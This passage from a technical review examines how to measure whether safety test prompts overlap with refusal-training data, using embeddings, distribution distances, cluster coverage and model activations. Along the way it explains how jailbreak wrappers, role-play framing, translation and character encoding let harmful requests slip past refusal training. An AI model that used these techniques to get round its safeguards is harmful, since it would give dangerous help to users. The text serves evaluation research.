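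The guard caught 99.9 percent of the Russian injections and 88 percent of the English ones. Having seen the Russian prompts may not explain this gap, because Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard of the same size from other developers, had a wider one, catching 89 percent of the Russian prompts and 73 percent of the English ones. The Russian versions may just be easier to recognise. Comparing several models on the same prompts helps to expose cases where overlap and success go together without one causing the other.

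Encoding defeats word matching in the same way. For example, "p1ck 4 l0ck" shares no word with "pick a lock". About 10 percent of the rows in the HiveTraceGuard-Pro corpus are mechanical alterations of other rows, made by methods such as swapping keyboard layouts, inserting symbols or replacing letters with digits. An altered test prompt could therefore have a near copy in the training data that the scan misses. Embeddings should cope better with translation if the encoder (the model that computes them) was trained on both languages. If the encoder cannot read a cipher, it may place all enciphered prompts close together, whatever they ask for.

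An auditor can translate every prompt into one language and decode any encoded text before matching, so that the distance reflects only what is being requested. But the language or encoding may be why a model fails. If a model refuses a request in English but answers it when it is written in a cipher, the distance between the decoded prompts is zero, which hides the failure. It is better to report the distance both before and after translation and decoding.

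Jailbreaks raise a similar difficulty because many put a short request inside a long role-play or set of instructions, and the same wrapper can be reused for hundreds of requests. A test prompt can therefore match the training data through its wrapper even if the request inside is new. Oblakov and colleagues found 10.0 percent overlap between their training data and the attack prompts in S-Eval, a public safety benchmark. All of the overlap came from one category, whose publicly available wrappers appear word for word in the training data.

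The guard flagged 99.6 percent of the prompts in that category and 78.4 percent of the other attack prompts. It may have learned to treat the wrappers as a sign of harm, in which case the higher rate came from the overlap in framing, regardless of how new the requests were. The category may also have been easier for unrelated reasons. A fair test would include harmless requests in the same wrappers and harmful requests in new ones.

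Embeddings can make the confusion worse. Suppose that an encoder represents a prompt as the average of its words' vectors, that the framing makes up 90 percent of the words, and that the framing and the requests all point in unrelated directions. Take f as the vector for the framing and a and b as the vectors for two different requests, all of length 1. The two framed prompts are then 0.9f + 0.1a and 0.9f + 0.1b, and their cosine similarity is

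0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99

The similarity between the first framed prompt and the plain version of its own request is

0.1 / √0.82 = 0.11

By this measure, a request for a bomb recipe inside a role-play is almost identical to a request for a cake recipe inside the same role-play, and has little in common with a plain request for a bomb recipe. The role-play version therefore looks distant from a plain request in the safety training data, but looks like a near copy of any training prompt that puts a different request in the same role-play.

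Real encoders do not weight all words equally, and a good one may give more weight to the request than to its framing. An auditor can check this by embedding one request in several framings and several requests in one framing. If the embeddings cluster by framing, the nearest-neighbour distance mostly measures differences in framing.

When a test set is built from templates, the simplest solution is to score the framing and the request separately, reporting the framing's distance from the framings in the training data and the request's distance from the requests there. NVIDIA's pipeline does part of this by stripping recurring templates and comparing parts of texts. Separating the two is harder for persuasive or past-tense prompts, where the framing and the request are the same sentence.

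### Duplicates with different wording

The most thorough evidence on paraphrased test items comes from tests of capability, not safety. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item in different words. Two of their four benchmarks consist of programming problems, one of logic puzzles and one of murder mysteries.

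Their fairly broad definition counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, so a harder problem that contains the test problem also counts. For refusal, a training prompt would be a duplicate if learning to refuse it were enough to refuse the test prompt. That would be circular in a study of whether distance predicts refusal, because the auditor would need to know how refusal generalises before measuring the distance. A safety audit needs a definition that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as whether both prompts ask for the same information or action.

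Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. For each item in the two programming benchmarks, they took candidates from the 0.1 percent of training items with the highest cosine similarity. A language model then classified each candidate as a duplicate or not, and a stronger model checked those classified as duplicates.

The researchers found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher, because the first judge missed 30.4 percent of the hand-labelled CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case or part of the training problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of the hand-labelled non-duplicates.

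Filters based on wording would have caught few of these duplicates:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates caught | MBPP duplicates caught |
|---|---|---|
| One shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 percent | 0.10 percent |
| One shared string of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 percent | 0.27 percent |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83 percent | 0.10 percent |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87 percent | 0.57 percent |

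Olmo 3's developers had also missed some exact copies. At least 49.5 percent of the test items in ZebraLogic, the set of logic puzzles, appeared in the model's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

The search also shows how well cosine similarity predicts duplication. Among the pairs the judge examined, fewer than 1 percent of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85 percent above 0.8. A cut-off at 0.8 would therefore wrongly count as duplicates a fair number of pairs that are alike only in topic or style, and would miss all the duplicates with lower scores.

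For CodeForces, 75.9 percent of the problems had a duplicate among the 100 closest training items that the researchers checked, but the closest item was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent. Checking only the nearest neighbour in an embedding space can thus often miss a duplicate. In a safety audit, it would be wise to retrieve many neighbours for each test prompt and have a judge check whether any of them is the same request.

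None of these thresholds carries over automatically to another encoder or another kind of text. Spiesberger and colleagues used UniXcoder, an encoder made for program code, as one baseline, with a cut-off of 0.8. It flagged 0.20 percent of the MBPP duplicates that their own search had retrieved with a different encoder. Someone who reports that a safety test set has no training prompt with a similarity above 0.8 should name the encoder and show what a score of 0.8 means for pairs of harmful prompts. That requires labelling a sample of pairs at each level of similarity, much as this study did for programming problems.

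### Whether similar training items help

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether duplicates affect scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of one half, the "seen" items. Then they tested it on the original items in both halves. As a control, they fine-tuned it on the training items with the most similar embeddings that were not duplicates. The table gives the accuracy in percent, with a range where they tried several kinds of duplicate or control:

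| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Similar items that were not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 65.3–68.6 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 22.9 |

Semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact copies on MuSR, helped less on the seen half of MBPP, and hardly helped on ZebraLogic. Similar items that were not duplicates gave no clear gain on any benchmark and lowered the score on ZebraLogic. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity alone does not explain the gains from duplicates. If that holds for refusal, an embedding distance that doesn't separate paraphrases from prompts that share only a topic would poorly predict which test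 prompts benefit from the training data.

The control has three weaknesses. On MuSR, the highest similarity between any test item and the training data was only around 0.4, so the "similar" items were not very similar. Olmo 3 had also already trained on the data the control items came from, so it may have learned little from repeating them. Finally, the two sets had solutions from different sources, since Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the duplicates' worked solutions for the experiment. A stronger control would use new problems on the same topics, with solutions from the same source. Earlier exposure also makes the results on two of the benchmarks harder to interpret. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, including many of the "unseen" ones, and on semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem. MuSR was the only benchmark for which the search found no earlier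 duplicates.

In a further experiment, they used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. They estimated from their search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item. They applied that rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates for each of 125 test items. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the seen items, and 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen items, than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference on unseen items arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

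Refusal may well generalise differently. A model only has to classify a request as harmful to refuse it, whereas solving a programming problem takes a particular algorithm, which another problem on the same topic may not supply. Training on a question about lock-picking could plausibly affect the response to one about stealing a car, though the two are not duplicates. It could also make the model refuse harmless questions about locks. These experiments therefore support using a judge to separate paraphrases from prompts that merely share a topic, but they do not show that only paraphrases matter for refusal.

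The MuSR results also show a limit of prompt-level distance. The model was trained on exact copies of half the test items, so the distance to the fine-tuning data was zero for that half and greater than zero for the other. Accuracy rose by about 21 points on both halves, so ranking the test items by distance to their nearest training item would not have predicted where the model improved. The two halves were random samples of the same kind of mystery, written by the same procedure, and training on one half was apparently enough to teach the model how to handle both.

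## Comparisons of whole prompt sets: distribution distances and cluster coverage

The simplest way to compare a whole test set with the safety training data is to average the prompt-level distances, but this loses too much information, including whether the test prompts cover all of the training data. Suppose each prompt is a point on a line, with half of the training prompts at −1 and half at +1. If all the test prompts are at +1, their average distance to the nearest training prompt is 0, even though none of them is near the training prompts at −1.

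Comparing centroids (average positions) can be just as misleading. If all the test prompts are at 0, both sets have their centroid at 0, so the distance between the centroids is 0 even though every test prompt is 1 away from its nearest training prompt. With real prompts, this could happen if the training data contained requests about poisoning and requests about hacking, and the test set asked how to hack a hospital's drug pumps.

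### Four distances between distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two prompts are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are random training prompts, Y and Y′ are random test prompts, and E means the average. MMD² is the average similarity within the training set, plus the average similarity within the test set, minus twice the average similarity between them. A common kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two prompts can be and still count as similar.

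For training prompts at −1 and +1 and test prompts at 0, a bandwidth of σ = 1 gives MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. With σ = 10, the kernel treats all the prompts as nearly identical, and MMD² falls to 0.00007. With σ = 0.1, it rises to 1.5. Researchers often set σ to the median distance between all pairs of prompts. That median changes with the test set, so comparisons of several test sets with the same training data should use one σ throughout.

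Small samples also affect MMD. The standard estimate, set out in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), leaves out comparisons of a prompt with itself, which would make small sets look further apart. For two samples of 100 prompts from the same distribution, with an average similarity of 0.5, including them raises the expected MMD² from 0 to 0.01. The standard estimate still varies from sample to sample, and *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that the threshold for calling two samples different typically depends on their sizes. An auditor can find a threshold by pooling the prompts, splitting the pool at random many times into sets of the original sizes, and recomputing MMD for each split. If the original MMD is higher than nearly all of these values, the test shows that the sets differ, but with enough prompts even a trivial difference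 will exceed the threshold.

The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) to the embeddings of each set and compares the two clouds:

d² = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½)

The μ's are the means of the training and test embeddings, the Σ's are their covariance matrices, which describe how each set spreads out, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. On a line, d² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The distance ignores every other difference in shape. Suppose an eighth of the test prompts are at −2, three quarters at 0 and an eighth at +2. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, the same as for the training prompts, so the Fréchet distance is 0 even though every test prompt is 1 away from the nearest training prompt.

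Estimating this distance takes a lot of data. For embeddings with 768 coordinates, each covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and a test set of a few hundred prompts cannot determine them. The estimated distance between two small samples can therefore be large even when they come from the same distribution.

MAUVE is a similarity score for comparing machine-written text with human text, and it works in four steps:

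1. Embed every text in both sets.
2. Cluster the two sets together with k-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until they settle.
3. Record the share of each set that falls in each cluster, as p for one set and q for the other.
4. Mix the two in every proportion, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and measure how far p and q each lie from the mixture.

The last step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖r) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ), which is zero when p and r are the same. Each mixture gives a pair of divergences, which MAUVE converts to numbers between 0 and 1 by taking exp(−c × KL), where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the curve formed by plotting these pairs. Sets with the same share in every cluster score 1, and sets with no cluster in common score about 0.004 when c is 5.

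*MAUVE* (2021), which introduced the MAUVE score, rejected the Fréchet distance for text. Machine-written text should drift further from human text as it gets longer, but the Fréchet distance fell with length under one common way of sampling from GPT-2 models. For prompts, which are not machine-written continuations, this result is mainly a warning that length can distort the Fréchet distance.

MAUVE scores depend on the number of texts and clusters. *SOL* (2026) held the model and dataset fixed and found that, with the standard choice of one cluster for every ten texts, the score had not stabilised even at 5,000 samples. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) found that smaller samples consistently inflate the score, making the two sets look more alike than they are. On one corpus, smaller samples also changed the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between results from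 128 and 1,024 samples. Many safety test sets have only a few hundred prompts, so their MAUVE scores are comparable only at equal sample sizes.

The fourth distance comes from a classifier. An evaluator labels each prompt by the set it came from, trains a classifier to predict the label, and measures its error on prompts left out of its training. The proxy A-distance is

2(1 − 2 × error)

A classifier error of 0.05 gives a distance of 1.8, and an error of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, gives 0. Researchers use this distance to approximate the divergence in the domain-adaptation bound. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022) includes a similar classifier-based distance among its measures for comparing text corpora.

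The two sets must carry equal weight in the error. With 9,500 training prompts and 500 test prompts, a classifier that always predicts "training" has an error of 5 percent and an apparent distance of 1.8. Too few examples usually make the distance too small, because the classifier learns badly. The distance also cannot exceed 2, so it cannot rank two test sets if the classifier separates both perfectly from the training data.

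The table applies these measures to two test sets on the line, with half of the training prompts at −1 and half at +1:

| Measure | All test prompts at 0 | Test prompts at −2 (⅛), 0 (¾) and +2 (⅛) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 0 | 0 |
| Average distance to the nearest training prompt | 1 | 1 |
| MMD², bandwidth 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fréchet distance | 1 | 0 |
| MAUVE, one cluster per position (1 means identical) | 0.004 | 0.004 |
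| Proxy A-distance, classifier with one cut-off | 1 | 0.75 |
| Proxy A-distance, classifier with two cut-offs | 2 | 1.5 |

### Separation by length or formatting

A classifier will use any feature that separates the two sets. If every training prompt ends with a full stop and no test prompt does, the proxy A-distance is 2, even if both sets contain the same requests. Real prompt sets can differ in length. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared five collections of safety prompts. Three had median lengths between 55 and 136 characters, and the other two had medians above 700. A classifier that saw only character counts could probably tell many of these prompts apart.

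To check for this, an evaluator can train a second classifier on length, punctuation and formatting alone. If it does as well as the first, the distance may have little to do with what the prompts ask for. Matching the two sets on length and removing shared templates before computing the distance would also help. As with translation, it is best to report the distance before and after these changes.

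The other three distances can have the same problem if the encoder represents length or style strongly. An encoder can also hide a difference. *SOL* found that MAUVE was insensitive to random token replacements near the start of a text when the embedding was the last hidden state of a left-to-right model. With such an encoder, a test set that adds an unusual preamble to familiar requests might look closer to the training data than it is.

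### Cluster coverage in two directions

Clustering shows where two sets differ, which a single distance cannot do. Suppose an auditor pools 1,000 safety training prompts with 100 test prompts and runs k-means with ten clusters:

| Cluster | Training prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 |
| 3 | 150 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 | 100, 100, 80, 50 and 20 | none |
| 9 | none | 15 |
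| 10 | none | 5 |

Eighty percent of the test prompts share a cluster with some training prompts, and 65 percent of the training prompts share a cluster with some test prompts. Of the 5 clusters that contain test prompts, 3 (60 percent) also contain training prompts. Of the 8 clusters that contain training prompts, the same 3 (37.5 percent) also contain test prompts. A paper could call any of these four percentages "coverage".

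Clusters 9 and 10 contain 20 test prompts and no training prompts, so those 20 test whether refusal extends to new requests. The test set has no prompts in clusters 4 to 8, which contain 350 training prompts, so the model could have learned to refuse those requests badly without any effect on its score.

The clusters also help interpret a failure rate. Suppose the model fails on 2 of the 80 test prompts in shared clusters and 10 of the other 20. Its overall failure rate is 12 percent, which describes neither group well. If half the prompts in a new version of the test came from clusters 9 and 10, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the overall failure rate would rise to about 26 percent without any change in the model.

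All these figures depend on the number of clusters and on sample size. If k-means with nine clusters merged clusters 3 and 9, the share of test prompts with training prompts in their cluster would rise from 80 to 95 percent. Even a random sample of 100 training prompts has a 13 percent chance of missing cluster 8, because that cluster holds only 2 percent of the training data. It makes sense to compute coverage for random samples of the training data first and then compare the test set's coverage with theirs.

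### Precision, recall, density and coverage

A related family of measures draws a ball around each prompt instead of using clusters. Each ball's radius is the distance from its prompt to the k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, whether training or test. The balls are therefore larger where prompts are sparse, unlike the fixed-radius balls in the coverage theory.

| Measure | Meaning for a training set and a test set |
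|---|---|
| Precision | Share of test prompts inside at least one training ball |
| Recall | Share of training prompts inside at least one test ball |
| Density | Average number of training balls that contain a test prompt, divided by k |
| Coverage | Share of test prompts whose own ball contains a training prompt |

Low precision means that many test prompts have no training neighbour, while low recall means that many training prompts have no test neighbour. Density is less vulnerable than precision to a single isolated training prompt, whose ball could be large enough to contain half the test set. The direction of coverage depends on which set's prompts the balls are centred on. If they are centred on training prompts, coverage is the share of training prompts with a test prompt nearby.

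*Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (2023) describes a distance equal to 1 minus the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Swapping the two values doesn't change the distance, so a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.3 gives 0.55, as does the reverse. But 90 percent of the test prompts are close to training prompts when precision is 0.9, compared with 30 percent when it is 0.3. For a safety test, it is much better to report precision and recall separately.

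The choice of k also matters. The same paper found that when two corpora contained paraphrases of each other, precision, recall and coverage all came close to 1 once k exceeded 3, so these metrics could no longer distinguish degrees of similarity.

Unequal set sizes can make matching sets look different. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, prove that if n test prompts and m reference prompts come from the same distribution, the expected coverage is at most 1 − (1 − k/n)^m. With k = 5 and 1,000 test prompts, this limit is 99 percent for 1,000 reference prompts but only 63 percent for 200. An auditor with only 200 prompts from the safety training data might wrongly conclude that more than a third of the test set was new.

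### Maps of safety benchmarks

Most published comparisons of safety prompt sets compare benchmarks with one another. Bennion and colleagues compared AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a set from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each, or 8,175 in total. They tried two encoders, two distance formulas and two methods of reducing embeddings to two dimensions, and chose MiniLM, straight-line distance and UMAP. They then grouped the prompts into six clusters with k-means. GPT-4 labelled each cluster by type of harm, based on a few of its prompts.

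Their main statistic is the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster, b is its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster, and the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. The average was 0.470 in the comparison of methods and 0.472 in a further run. A prompt with a score of 0.47 is roughly half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster.

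The silhouette score measures how well separated the types of harm are, not the benchmarks. If all five benchmarks had the same share of prompts in each cluster, the score could still be 0.47. The evidence that the benchmarks differ comes from where their prompts fall on the map. The Gretel set is concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The score may also overstate the separation, because Bennion and colleagues chose their method partly for its high silhouette score and because UMAP tends to pull neighbouring points together. One of their two checks on the number of clusters indicated five, and the other indicated six. They acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances and that the choice of encoder limits the analysis.

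In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the breadth of their benchmark with that of two older ones, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. SoSBench has 3,000 harmful prompts about six scientific fields. They embedded 300 prompts from each benchmark with the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 and used t-SNE to plot the embeddings in two dimensions. The SoSBench prompts spread over more of the plot, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that they cover a "much broader range".

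A two-dimensional plot of prompt embeddings can't establish how far apart benchmarks are or how broad each one is. If four prompts are all the same distance from each other in the embedding space, no arrangement on a flat page can keep those six distances equal. At the corners of a square, for example, the diagonals are 41 percent longer than the sides. With hundreds of prompts and hundreds of dimensions, the distortion is far worse. UMAP and t-SNE are designed mainly to keep close neighbours together, so the gaps between groups on the page are unreliable. t-SNE also expands tight groups and shrinks loose ones, so the area a benchmark occupies is a poor measure of its breadth. The average distance between pairs of prompts within each benchmark, measured in the original embedding space, would be a more direct test of breadth.

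Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's violation rate can be as low as 0 on AdvBench but was 50.3 percent on SoSBench. Nobody measured how far either set lies from the safety training data, so distance may not explain the gap. The two rates also come from different judges, Llama Guard for AdvBench and GPT-5 for SoSBench. Jiang and colleagues also used three small models to screen out prompts that did not produce harmful answers, so SoSBench would probably be harder than an unscreened set at the same distance.

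*ExpGuard* (2026) measures overlap between datasets without a map. It embeds the prompts in a new moderation dataset with MiniLM and finds the highest cosine similarity between each one and the prompts in three older datasets. The overlap was 5.1 percent with WildGuardMix, 5.7 percent with SALAD-Bench and 18.6 percent with BeaverTails. The paper attributes the last figure to HH-RLHF, a collection that both the new dataset and BeaverTails draw on. The method gave the highest overlap for the one dataset with a known connection, which is a useful check on it. Like the two maps, however, this comparison does not measure the distance from a benchmark to the data used to train a particular model to refuse.

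### Coverage of a model's safety concepts

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much of a reference set a test suite covers. The reference set is 100 harmful calibration prompts from the same benchmark as the test prompts, not the safety training data. They record the tested model's activations on these prompts, find the 64 directions along which the activations vary most, and group the prompts into 32 clusters. They then assign each test prompt to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its activations. Cluster coverage is the share of the 32 clusters with at least one test prompt.

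RACC has five other criteria. Three check, for each direction, whether some test prompt activates it strongly, whether it is ever among a prompt's strongest directions, and how much of its range the suite covers. A fourth counts pairs of directions that are active together. The fifth counts clusters that contain a test prompt unusually far from the centre.

To test the criteria, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompt to a basic suite. A good criterion should rise most for successful jailbreaks and hardly at all for rephrased or harmless prompts. Cluster coverage changed as follows, on average over three models with about 7 billion parameters:

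| Prompts added | ORBench-Toxic | SorryBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts from the benchmark | +13.2 percent | +6.0 percent |
| Successful jailbreaks | +26.8 percent | +7.3 percent |
| Rephrased versions of existing prompts | +4.9 percent | +0.4 percent |
| Harmless prompts | +1.2 percent | 0 percent |

Older criteria that count active neurons did much worse on harmless prompts. When the researchers added harmless prompts, the average on ORBench-Toxic rose by 43 percent for these older criteria and 2.7 percent for the RACC criteria.

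Another experiment shows how much the reference set affects cluster coverage. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from two categories of harm, then tested suites that shared both, one or neither. Compared with the suites that shared both, coverage was 17 percent lower in those that shared one and 42 percent lower in those that shared neither.

Cluster coverage also depends on the number of clusters. For the model Vicuna on ORBench-Toxic, the basic suite covered 94 percent of 16 clusters, 77 percent of 32 and 62 percent of 64. At all three settings, successful jailbreaks raised Vicuna's coverage on this benchmark by less than ordinary extra prompts did, which is the opposite of the main result. These results cast some doubt on Wei and colleagues' description of their criteria as robust to such settings. With 100 calibration prompts and 32 clusters, each cluster has only about three prompts,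 so some instability is likely.

An auditor with access to the safety training data could use it in place of the calibration set. Cluster coverage would then measure how much of the training data the test suite checks, but not how new the test prompts are, because each test prompt counts towards its nearest cluster, however far away that is. If the auditor had clustered only the training prompts in the ten-cluster example, clusters 9 and 10 would not exist, and their 20 test prompts would count towards the other eight clusters. The criterion for prompts far from a cluster's centre would be a better guide to novelty.

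### Distance from ordinary safe use

Ganguly and colleagues measure distance from harmless prompts instead. Their detector, T3, uses about 40,000 ordinary requests from three public instruction datasets as its reference set. It embeds each new prompt with three encoders and calculates precision, recall, density and coverage for that prompt alone under each encoder, giving 12 numbers. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts then scores how unusual these numbers are. T3 thus compares test prompts with its own training data, which is separate from any language model's refusal training data.

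Its main score is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher anomaly score than a random safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives results for one of its two versions, along with the share of safe prompts it flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 percent of the harmful ones:

| Harmful texts | AUROC | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
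| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 2 percent |
| AdvBench | 0.96 | 17 percent |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 59 percent |
| BeaverTails | 0.61 | 88 percent |
| XSTest | 0.58 | 88 percent |

The other version did better on BeaverTails and XSTest, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.68, but the guard model DuoGuard reached about 0.85 on both. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred responses from HH-RLHF as the safe set and rejected ones as the harmful set, every method performed close to chance. The preferred and rejected responses had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

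The best results may partly reflect differences between datasets, because the harmful texts in these tests came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the instruction datasets. A tweet differs from an instruction in many ways besides being offensive, and T3 might score harmless tweets as unusual too. OR-Bench partly controls for this because it contains harmless prompts that look risky. There, T3's two versions flagged 22 and 25 percent of safe prompts at the same 95 percent threshold.

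The distance formula also made a large difference. In a demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, straight-line distance from the average safe embedding gave an AUROC of 0.73. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the safe embeddings spread in each direction, gave 0.94 with the same embeddings.

A high T3 score does not mean that a language model is likely to fail on a prompt. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is far from ordinary use, but probably close to many prompts the model has learned to refuse. A harmful request phrased as a routine chemistry question could be close to ordinary use and far from every refused training prompt. If refusal depends on similarity to refused prompts, the model would be more likely to fail on the chemistry question, despite its lower T3 score.

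## Measurements inside the evaluated model: activations and likelihoods

An external encoder may place two prompts close together even though the tested model treats them differently. For example, an encoder built to capture meaning will probably place a past-tense question close to its present-tense version, but the tested model could refuse one and answer the other. Researchers can look for such differences in the tested model's activations. If the model treats two prompts differently, their activations must differ somewhere, though not necessarily at the layer and token researchers record.

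### From a prompt to a distance

A language model processes a prompt layer by layer, and each layer produces one vector for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 vectors. To turn these into a distance, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Choose one or more token positions and pool their vectors, usually by averaging them.
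3. Do the same for every prompt in the reference set.
4. Calculate how far the test prompt's vector lies from the reference vectors.

Researchers choose the layer largely by convention. *LPDS* (2026), which measures how far a model's answer to a reasoning problem lies from its correct answers, uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, based on initial experiments. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, picked the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, this layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which group of prompts Tsatsos left out. An evaluator who tries many layers and reports the one where distance best predicts failure will overstate the relationship, so it is better to select the layer using separate prompts. *TrajGuard* (2026), a jailbreak detector,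 uses layers selected on jailbreaks that share no prompts or templates with its test set.

The token position matters because most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Averaging the vectors of all tokens gives a long role-play more weight than the short request inside it. Tsatsos compromises by averaging the vectors of the last eight tokens.

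Safety training may also affect some token positions more than others. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect the authorship of texts in models before and after post-training. At the text's own tokens, probes trained on one version worked nearly as well on the other. At the last position, probes trained and tested on the same version still worked, but in four of six model families they did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. A distance measured at the last token could therefore change between versions even if the model represents the text in much the same way.

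Let h(t) be the pooled vector of a test prompt t, R the reference set, μ the mean of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The usual distances are:

| Distance | Formula |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | min over r in R of ‖h(t) − h(r)‖ |
| Centroid | ‖h(t) − μ‖ |
| Mahalanobis | √((h(t) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(t) − μ)) |

Mahalanobis distance divides each part of a prompt's displacement from the mean by how much the reference prompts vary in that direction. Suppose the training prompts vary widely in length, giving their activations a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, but little in tone, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 along another. A test prompt 10 units from the mean along the length direction has a centroid distance of 10 but a Mahalanobis distance of 1, so it is ordinary. A prompt only 2 units from the mean along the tone direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 4,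 and few training prompts, if any, lie that far out. This rescaling explains why Mahalanobis distance separated toxic from safe texts much better than straight-line distance in the demonstration by Ganguly and colleagues.

As with the Fréchet distance, the covariance matrix is hard to estimate, and with only 800 training prompts for 4,096 coordinates it has no inverse. *TrajGuard* reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, then shrinks the covariance estimate to make it more stable. These fixes matter most in directions where the training prompts barely vary, because the formula divides by very small numbers there. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests a version that uses only the top principal components (the directions of greatest variation). That version is more stable but misses any novelty in the directions it drops.

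*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance to a guard model's safety training data. It calculates one mean for the safe training prompts and another for the unsafe ones, with a shared covariance matrix, and flags a new prompt if it is too far from both means. The distance to the nearer mean is a reasonable measure of novelty, but an evaluator who wants to predict refusal also needs to know which mean is nearer.

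### Why a distant group can look close

Mahalanobis distance can place abnormal texts closer to the reference data than normal texts, even when the activations contain information that helps distinguish the two. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted the distance to normal texts and tested whether abnormal texts scored higher. The features were nine summaries of how a text's representation changes across the layers of Qwen3-0.6B. For hateful tweets the AUROC was 0.444, which means they tended to score lower than normal tweets. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644.

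Saghir attributes the reversal to how tightly each group clusters. A group's mean squared distance is the squared distance of its centre from the reference mean, plus the group's spread around that centre. With nine features, the reference texts have a mean squared distance of about 9, all of it from spread. A group with a squared centre distance of 1 and a spread of 6 has a mean of 7, so it looks closer than the reference texts even though its centre is farther from the reference mean. Saghir found this pattern for hateful tweets and for toxic conversations.

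Safety test sets built from one template could easily form such a tight cluster. An evaluator can check for this by reporting the distance between the groups' centres separately from the spread of each group. Adjusting the spread does not always help. When Saghir artificially gave both groups equal spread, the AUROC rose to 0.545 for hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam. The original score ranked spam correctly, as it did jailbreaks in the development data, so the reversal depends on the kind of text.

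Prompt length affects activation scores too. Another score that Saghir tested detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 among texts of similar length.

### Unfamiliar attacks among helpful requests

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of failed refusals in the model's activations. Their paper, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, is the published version of the refusal-training study described earlier. They trained the base Llama-3.1-8B model separately on two training sets, one with 800 harmful prompts and one with 5,000. GPT-4o wrote the responses for both sets.

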